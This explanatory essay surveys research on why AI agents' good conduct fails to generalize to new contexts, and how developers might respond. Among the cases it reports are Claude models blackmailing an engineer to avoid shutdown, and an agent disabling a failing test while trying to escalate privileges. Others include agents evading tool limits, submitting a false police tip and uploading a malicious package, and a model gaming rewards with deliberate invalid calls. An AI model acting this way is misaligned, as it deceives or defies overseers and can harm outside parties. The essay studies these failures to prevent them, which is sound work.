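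In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorizing a route. But in training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

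The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Collecting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward in every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

The agent's score understated this failure, because a character running to the right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later replication with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. That small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

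A little variety of the right kind in training corrected much of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept heading there until the training mazes scattered the cheese over quite a large area.

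The training levels varied in layout and obstacles, which made the agent skilful but gave it no evidence about which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues list a diverse training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent with narrow training tends to memorize sequences of actions and fail in new contexts. A larger set of training environments could therefore turn an agent that is too incompetent to do harm in new contexts into one that capably pursues the wrong goal there.

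In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An office agent trained where access is always scarce might similarly gather permissions its task does not require.

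These were small networks trained only on games. Before its first training environment, a language model has already learned from a great deal of text about honesty, privacy and rules, which could make it more likely to learn the intended goal.

### Could a few examples set an agent's conduct?

Conduct may depend less on separate habits for each context than on a general disposition. If so, a few examples could shape conduct in every context. Some evidence for a general disposition comes from emergent misalignment, which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Models that learned to write insecure code also began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively.

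Anthropic found a similar effect in 2025 with real coding environments used to develop Claude. The study concerned reward hacking, earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the experimental model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. A faulty checker in a few coding environments could therefore damage an agent's conduct in contexts unrelated to code.

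Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They used a language model to write conversations about 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and avoidance of unnecessary risk, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. They then trained one model with reinforcement learning, using these conversations for 5 percent of the training and standard data for the rest. They trained a comparison model with the same amount of computation on standard data alone.

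The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that had no connection to these conversations. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, which the added conversations did not specifically address.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model trained on them outperformed the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. On coding problems that no honest solution can pass, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This is a large improvement from unrelated training, though the model still cheated often.

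In a control experiment, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. Covering a situation in training was therefore not enough, and the reward also had to depend on how the model behaved in it.

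Despite these results, good conduct in one kind of situation seems to be a weak guide to conduct in another. If a single disposition controlled everything, a model that scored well on one test of conduct should score well on the others. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between tests was only 0.107, where 1 is perfect agreement. The strongest common factor accounted for 28 percent of the variation, compared with 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. Noisy tests would lower both figures, so the true relationship may be stronger.

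### The same rule with and without tools

Good conduct can weaken when a model moves from conversation to action. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open models on identical prompts with and without tools. The models worked in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums to get around the limit. In one case, the prompt requested a $2,000 transfer and called it an internal correction. The model refused because of the limit when it had no tools, but with tools it proposed and made two separate $1,000 transfers.

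Without tools, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules, and Mistral 7B did so in at most 18 percent of cases for any type of prompt. The table shows how often each model broke or tried to break the rules when it had tools.

| Type of prompt | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 63% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
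| Claim of administrative authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

The two conditions are not fully comparable, because a model without tools can break the rules only in words. Some violations may also be failures of competence, especially where the model had to do arithmetic first. Oddly, Llama broke the rules far more often after plain requests than in emergencies. Still, the experiment shows that a correct refusal in chat is poor evidence of what the same model will do with a payment tool.

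Trained personality weakens in a similar way. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion weights to show each of ten traits in chat, such as being sarcastic, poetic or loving. They then tested how well a classifier could recognize the trait from the model's writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat replies but only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails that the models wrote while working through a task with tools. Chance was about 0.09, so some of the character survived. When the models drafted the emails in chat instead, much of the lost character returned, which suggests that working with tools caused most of the drop and the email format caused the rest.

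### Why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail

Anthropic found the same problem in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes took very harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and tried to correct it.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the problem to a gap in training. Nearly all of the environments used to teach Claude 4 to avoid harm were conversations without tool calls, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. They also considered whether the conduct training or the training in other abilities had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but they think both explanations are unlikely because conduct kept improving during reinforcement learning.

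Researchers suggest that when conduct training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It may treat a dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and continue the story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train on similar dilemmas. They generated thousands of dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and could reach it unethically, and kept only the responses that avoided the unethical action. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of data are given in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

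| Additional training | Amount of data | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with harmless responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on harmless responses alone achieved surprisingly little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests. The responses in the third and fourth rows made the same harmless choice but also explained it. The researchers produced these responses by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be honest and to leave important decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training.

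In the last row, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. An earlier automatic response had cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to pick a threshold, recommends finding out why that response failed, and suggests automating only defences that are easy to reverse.

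In the final step of preparing this data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent, so the advice about dilemmas was of little use unless it had been rewritten this way.

Training on close copies of the tests lowered the measured rate of misconduct in the three scenarios but did not improve results on a broader set of automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in testing. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on copies of the tests.

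Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not target blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In smaller models, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in environments that also taught them to avoid harm.

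In a separate experiment, the researchers left the users' messages unchanged but added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) more varied and complex. The tools were never needed, and a human was always present in the conversation. Even so, a model that trained partly in these environments improved faster on the three scenarios than one that trained only in plain chat. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results.

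### Was the cause better coverage or generalization?

The experiment with unneeded tools seems at first to support the counter-claim, because a simple change of format improved conduct in situations that the training did not resemble. The altered environments were still conversations about harmful requests, while in the tests an AI works alone and discovers an opportunity for blackmail.

But the change also improved coverage. In the earlier conversations, the factor "tools available" almost always had the same value, so the model got little evidence about whether its rules applied when it had tools. The extra environments varied that factor, much as the 2 percent of unusual levels varied the position of the coin. Covering single factors and pairs takes few environments, as the calculations with covering arrays showed. On this reading, the developers had to vary an important factor, and the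 model then generalized to most of the combinations.

The experiment doesn't isolate the tools' effect, because the system prompts changed at the same time. Some of the new prompts also described circumstances in which a harmful request might seem acceptable, which made the conversations harder as well as more varied.

Coverage is a weaker explanation for the success of the advice data. These were chat conversations without tool calls, the same format as the training that had not fixed the problem, yet misconduct fell from 22 to about 1 percent. The lack of tool calls in the earlier training therefore can't have been the whole problem. Good reasons for respecting oversight apply equally to giving advice and using tools, so a model that has learned those reasons may need less training in each format.

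### Why explanations might help

When several goals fit the same training examples, an explanation can rule some of them out. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights to express the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American ones. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After identical training on cheese, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

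The same method reduced misconduct by agents. In the tests, a model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. Li and colleagues first trained models on documents explaining the intended principles, including why fear of termination can distort judgment, and then on simple conversations that followed those principles. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

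The documents may mainly reduce the number of training conversations needed. With far more conversations that included reasoning, up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions then misbehaved too rarely for the test to distinguish them.

Li and colleagues also tried expanding a set of five rules, either with the reasons for each rule or with detailed subrules that covered more cases. Both reduced misconduct, but the reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with reasons and to 12 percent with subrules. This is modest evidence that explaining a rule can work better than listing more of its applications.

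### When documents made no difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose badly, and gave a third neither set. They then used mathematics, coding and related questions to train all three to reason, with no safety training.

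On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy that had read about good AIs did best and the copy that had read about bad AIs did worst, as expected. The difference faded in less similar tests. In chat, these two copies behaved similarly on all but two tests, and on one of those the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved better. When the copies acted as agents, their three averages did not differ significantly.

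Several differences between the experiments could explain why Anthropic's researchers had more success. The OpenAI documents described particular choices by fictional AIs, whereas the Anthropic documents mostly explained principles that the model itself should follow. Li and colleagues found that documents were much less effective without later examples of good conduct, which the OpenAI models did not receive. When Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the benefit would last, their reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers.

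That last difference matters for agents because most environments reward only task success. If good conduct lasts only when later training continues to reward it, developers would have to reward it in each new round of training.

### Broader training and tests that models recognize

Developers could broaden the training for conduct by including more kinds of decision, such as whether to evade human control or how to treat an instruction that conflicts with the agent's goals. They could also vary irrelevant details, such as the setting and the length of the task, so that the agent learns to ignore them. The argument for broader training is that training only on small tasks leaves the agent's conduct in the most dangerous decisions to chance. Even a small share of more varied examples might help, as the coin placements did.

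It is hard to know which details to vary in training. Text has no obvious counterpart to the position of a coin, and varying every detail would spread the examples very thinly. A model may also make finer distinctions than its trainers intended. For example, it could have separate internal representations of honesty in general and honesty when somebody can check, and training might strengthen only the second.

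Another objection is that if the training dilemmas resemble each other, a model may learn to recognize tests and behave well in anything that looks like one. Making the dilemmas stranger might not help, because very unusual situations can look artificial. Anthropic's experience supports this objection somewhat. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a report released with the model, Anthropic withheld full results for the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. According to a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger, the model often said it was being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results as a guide to real behaviour.

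These were also the only two released models that Anthropic had trained on close copies of the dilemmas. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, since models can learn to recognize tests in other ways. Recognizing tests could also have improved some of the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. The models in those experiments finished their original training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so they could not have read about the scenarios, but they might still have noticed that a story was contrived.

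More varied training might reduce the problem, and training on advice conversations avoids part of it because those conversations don't resemble the tests. Developers would still need tests that differ from everything in training, and they run out of these as they add training data in response to new failures. Since reporting progress on the blackmail scenarios, Anthropic has published case studies of other misconduct, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

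### Unintended actions on real websites

Recorded incidents avoid some of these doubts because the consequences are real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action by Claude:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a token or fee that restricted access to data
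- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty.

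Here the agent was competent enough to find and submit the form, but the statement was false. This matches the argument's prediction that skill will carry over to new contexts where good conduct does not. However, a list of incidents can't show that unfamiliar contexts caused them. The agent might have met similar forms in training and been rewarded for completing them, or it might have assumed that the website was part of a simulation. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find the closest training environments, check what those rewarded, and rerun the task with one feature changed at a time. The list also can't show how often such actions occur without a count of comparable sessions in which nothing went wrong.

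The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent). Few ordinary users would create such conditions, so the rate is weak evidence about everyday use.

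Anthropic looked more closely at causes in a September 2026 assessment of four earlier and more serious incidents. In each, a Claude model was working on a simulated hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence against this. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

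The investigation found no single cause in training. Biased reasoning of this kind appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more environments for conduct reduced such reasoning on a test kept out of training. Anthropic also found that its testing before release had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

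## What can developers do about contexts that no environment covers?

The argument's third premise, that environment suites grow far more slowly than the number of possible contexts, rests mostly on the cost of building environments by hand. Language models can now write environments for a tiny fraction of that cost. This weakens the premise, but a system that generates environments still produces only the kinds of context that its design allows. For contexts it doesn't produce, developers can train the agent on real use, let it find out what it needs during the task, or have it act cautiously when a situation is unfamiliar.

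### How a generator builds an environment

The survey of environment engineering by Li and colleagues describes several starting points for generators that write environments as code. Some generators turn existing tasks, such as bug reports, into programs that an agent can act on. Others make simplified copies of real websites or operating systems. The least constrained generators invent the whole setting, and they need the most checking.

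*Agent World Model* invents its settings, starting from the names of 100 popular websites:

1. A language model proposes new apps and websites. Filters remove near-duplicates, limit common categories such as online shopping, and reject sites that people mainly read, such as news sites. This leaves 1,000 scenarios.
2. The model writes ten tasks for each scenario.
3. It designs a database that the tasks require and fills it with sample records.
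4. It writes the tools, about 35 per environment, in roughly 2,000 lines of code.
5. It writes a checker that compares the database before and after an attempt. During training, the same model uses this comparison and the record of the attempt to decide whether the agent completed the task.

If the code fails to run, the generator sends the error message back to the model, which gets up to five tries. *EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter filter. One model makes 100 test calls to each environment's tools, including deliberate mistakes such as deleting a file that does not exist. Another model reads the code and judges whether the tools responded correctly. The researchers discard any environment that passes fewer than 85 percent of these tests.

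Generated environments still contain many faults. When two language models reviewed 100 environments from *Agent World Model*, one found bugs in 74 percent of them and the other in 83 percent. They judged 14.0 and 11.5 percent of the tasks, respectively, impossible to complete.

### How far cheap environments go

*Agent World Model* generated environments for about 57 cents each, compared with about $20,000 for a hand-built replica of a website. For the earlier example of random samples from contexts with ten factors, each with ten equally likely values, the table adds the cost of enough environments to bring the expected number of missing combinations below one.

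| Factors that matter jointly | Environments needed | Cost at 57 cents each | Cost at $20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 837 | $480 | $17 million |
| 3 | 11,690 | $6,700 | $234 million |
| 4 | 146,000 | $83,000 | $2.9 billion |
| 5 | 1.7 million | $970,000 | $34 billion |
| 10 | 230 billion | $131 billion | $4.6 quadrillion |

Because generation is cheap, developers can therefore afford to cover combinations of four or five factors, but not of all ten. The agent also has to practise in each environment, which takes computing power. *Agent World Model* used only about half of its environments for training because its computing power was limited.

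Generators can also make new tasks by recombining parts. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in every round of training. Their program selects up to ten tools from a large collection and varies the user's expertise, the clarity of the request and the length of the conversation. An 8-billion-parameter model then writes the task, plays the user, invents the tools' responses and scores the attempt. The tools' responses don't have to be true, because an agent can learn to give a weather tool the right city and date even if the forecast is made up.

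### What a generator leaves out

More samples help only with contexts that the generator can produce. Suppose that a share s of real use lies outside its support, meaning the set of cases it has some chance of producing. After N samples, the unseen mass is

s + (1 − s) × u(N),

where u(N) is the unseen mass among the contexts it can produce. As N grows, u(N) shrinks but s stays the same. If s is 20 percent, even an unlimited number of samples misses a fifth of real use.

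When people choose categories in advance, they limit which contexts the training environments can cover. Tang and colleagues use 49 categories of tools, three levels of user expertise and three levels of clarity. Their program uses up one category before drawing from the next, so tools from different categories rarely appear together. A suite built this way could consist of groups of tools with few links between them, which can prevent an agent from learning how parts combine.

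Another limit is the range of situations that the generating model produces. *Agent World Model* found that its environments stayed varied as their number grew, with almost no overlap in tool names. But this doesn't measure how well the environments cover real use. A thousand environments can all differ from each other and still never include a user who changes the goal halfway through. Li and colleagues list bias relative to the real world as an unsolved problem.

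Generators also leave out what a program can't easily run or check. *Agent World Model* excludes tasks that depend on clicking through pages and leaves tasks that span several environments to future work. It also assumes the user has already logged in, so agents get no direct training in access limits. The researchers warn that an over-eager agent could access data without authorization. Song and colleagues score only the final state of the environment, so an agent loses no reward for reading a stranger's records without changing them.

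Some projects widen the range of contexts that their training environments cover. *Agent-World* takes its themes from real tool servers and fills its databases with information from the web. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a language model to simulate things that are hard to write as programs, such as search engines, but the simulation is less predictable than code. This may matter, because in *Agent World Model*'s tests, agents trained in coded environments scored higher overall than agents trained on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the tools.

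### Spending a fixed budget

Even when environments are cheap, a developer can afford to train on only a limited number. Suppose a support agent has 40 tools, each task uses two of them, and the budget covers 200 environments. Ten of the 780 possible pairs account for half of real use, and these ten involve 20 different tools. The other 770 pairs share the remaining half equally.

The developer could build 20 environments for each common pair of tools, but the agent would then never practise with half of its tools. Alternatively, the developer could build one environment for each of 200 pairs, including the ten common ones, so that every tool is paired with ten others.

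Assume the agent succeeds in

- 95 percent of tasks with a pair it has practised 20 times,
- 85 percent with a pair it has practised once,
- 70 percent with a new pair of tools it has practised separately,
- 30 percent if either tool is new to it.

If the developer repeats the common pairs, the agent has practised both tools in 180 of the uncommon pairs, and the other 590 include at least one new tool. The success rate on uncommon pairs is then (180 × 70 + 590 × 30) / 770, or about 39 percent. If the developer spreads the budget, the agent practises 190 of the uncommon pairs and knows both tools in the other 580. The rate is then (190 × 85 + 580 × 70) / 770, or about 74 percent. The table gives overall success rates under these assumptions and two variations on them.

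| Assumption | Repeat common pairs | Spread across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 67% | 79% |
| New pairs of practised tools succeed only 30 percent of the time | 62.5% | 64% |
| Common pairs make up 90 percent of use | 89% | 84% |

Spreading the budget helps greatly if the agent can combine tools it has practised separately, and very little if it can't. Repeating the common pairs is better if they make up nearly all use. If c is the common pairs' share of use, G is the gain on uncommon pairs from spreading, and L is the loss on common ones, spreading is better when (1 − c)G > cL.

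The developer could also compromise by building ten environments for each common pair, which would leave 100 environments, enough to give each of the other 20 tools five different partners. If failures in rare contexts do more harm, the developer should spend more of the budget on those contexts than their frequency alone would justify.

### Training on real use

A developer with a popular product can draw training tasks from what its users do. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that a simulated computer can be very realistic, but the person using it is much harder to simulate.

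Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users, and turns users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, this training increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent.

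Real use contains far more rare combinations than a suite of training environments can. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. At that volume, a combination that occurs once in 100,000 requests would appear about 4,000 times a day.

But this method works only after a product has users, and they suffer the first mistakes in each new context. If a mistake can't be undone, developers learn about it too late to repair the damage. User reactions also provide little evidence of some kinds of misconduct, because a programmer may keep an edit without knowing that the agent read private files to write it.

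The model can exploit these rewards too. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Users will also have fewer chances to react as tasks get longer, though each reaction will cover a complete result.

### Finding out during the task

An agent can sometimes handle a new context without further training, by reading documentation, trying things and using the results. In *Agent World Model*'s tests, for example, agents could list the available tools and read their descriptions before calling them. Adapting this way takes much less compute than retraining and works for tools that did not exist during training. But it takes extra steps, and experimenting is risky when actions have lasting effects.

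Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, show how much an agent's success depends on the information it has. They altered programming and database tasks so that three to five important details in each were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database question asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when the researchers supplied all the details, but only 39.3 percent when it had to notice the problems and ask about them.

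Exploring helped the model notice gaps. On the database tasks, it asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the instructions. Exploring couldn't fill the gaps, however, because only a simulated colleague could provide the answers.

Agents can also receive clear feedback and fail to act on it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles such as read-only files to coding tasks. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by its fifth step that only a person with higher privileges could unlock the files. It kept retrying, tried to gain those privileges itself and disabled the failing test. Across eight models, in 98.6 percent of runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help, yet in about a third it continued until it ran out of steps.

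### Plaut's case for caution

Plaut's research agenda is based on the view that many safety failures are due to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. Plaut doesn't attribute every failure to this, since a fault may already be present in training and go unnoticed, or several agents may cause harm together even though each behaves safely on its own.

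Plaut argues that more training can't remove distribution shift. Covering every situation is difficult, and the world keeps changing, so an agent may eventually face situations that were impossible when it was trained. Developers also can't count on the agent to generalize correctly every time, because training data may not determine the right action, as with the coffee robot and the vase. Constant human supervision would be too slow and need too many people, and an AI supervisor could misgeneralize in the same way as the agent.

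The agenda therefore proposes that agents learn to recognize when they are uncertain or in unfamiliar situations. They should then ask for help, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback plan until it arrives. This would let one person supervise many agents.

Two mathematical results support the proposal. They address the problem that an agent can't safely learn by trial and error if a single mistake is irreparable. In the first, the agent can ask a mentor to demonstrate the right action, and what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Let R(T) be the reward the agent loses over T steps compared with the mentor, and Q(T) the number of times it asks. Plaut and colleagues prove that some algorithm achieves

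R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0.

In the long run, the agent does almost as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The proof assumes the agent can perfectly measure how similar two situations are, which Plaut considers unrealistic.

The second result does not require a mentor. The agent can act, or abstain and receive a reward of zero, and it gradually explores outwards from situations like those in training. This works if rewards change smoothly as situations become less familiar, and if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The second condition would not hold if the world changed.

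As part of the same agenda, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested giving language-model agents the option to quit a task, using 12 models and 144 simulated tasks. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But the experiment didn't compare these instructions with a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what helped.

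### Would an agent notice an unfamiliar combination?

A detector may miss a new combination of traits if each trait is familiar. In the earlier example of 50 independent traits, each present in 10 percent of sessions, a detector that looks for rare traits would never flag a session. A detector that flags any session with five traits that never occur together in a suite of 2,000 environments would flag more than half of all sessions. A useful detector has to pick out the combinations that change which action is right, and the agent may not have learned which ones do.

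Unfamiliar contexts can be hard to detect. In the game CoinRun, agents ran to the end of the level and ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Plaut and colleagues let the agent hand control to an expert, but several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level, probably because only the position of the coin, a small and familiar object, had changed.

Two simple rules worked better. Under the first, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. Under the second, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that took a long time was likely to ask at some point. Plaut points out that the second rule worked only because pursuing the wrong goal in CoinRun did no harm in the meantime.

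One reply is that the detector needs a better measure of similarity. If a shop has special rules for sale items bought with gift cards, a good measure would count such a purchase as unlike the others. Whether existing detectors learn such measures is an open question.

A model's confidence may also help. In a study of 15 language models by Plaut and colleagues, answers that the model gave a higher probability were more likely to be correct, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. However, the study covered only multiple-choice questions, and an agent can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

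Agents can also base their caution on what an action might do instead of how familiar the situation is. The detailed instructions in the quitting experiment told agents to stop if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. An agent following that rule might hesitate before deleting a customer's account even if the request looked familiar, though it would still have to recognize the possible harm.

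### How often would it ask?

Frequent requests for help could cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. Suppose that one task in 1,000 needs help, and a detector catches 90 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the others. In a million tasks a day, it would produce 900 useful requests and 9,990 unnecessary ones. At five minutes each, answering all 10,890 would take about 113 people working eight hours a day.

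A heavy tail makes this worse. With the exponent of 1.2 used earlier, 28 percent of use is still of a kind not yet seen after 4,000 samples. An agent that asked about every new kind would be asking in more than a quarter of its sessions. It therefore has to generalize across most new contexts and ask only about the ones that matter.

Training can also lead a model to ask questions for the wrong reasons. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's Composer model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Cursor had to change the reward to stop the model from making fewer and fewer edits.

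Plaut replies that developers should not use agents in high-stakes work unless they can supervise them at least partly. For ordinary work, the practical hope is to train agents to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalized it for irrelevant or repeated ones. The model found more gaps and wasted fewer questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This is encouraging evidence that the skill would carry over to other contexts, but it is limited because both kinds of task had the same types of gap and the same tool for asking questions.

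Giving agents a clear way to hand a task to a person helps even without training. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for this, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The share in which the agent made an unsafe request, such as guessing a password, after it had enough evidence to stop fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. A few agents gave up on problems that a retry would have solved, and one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool.
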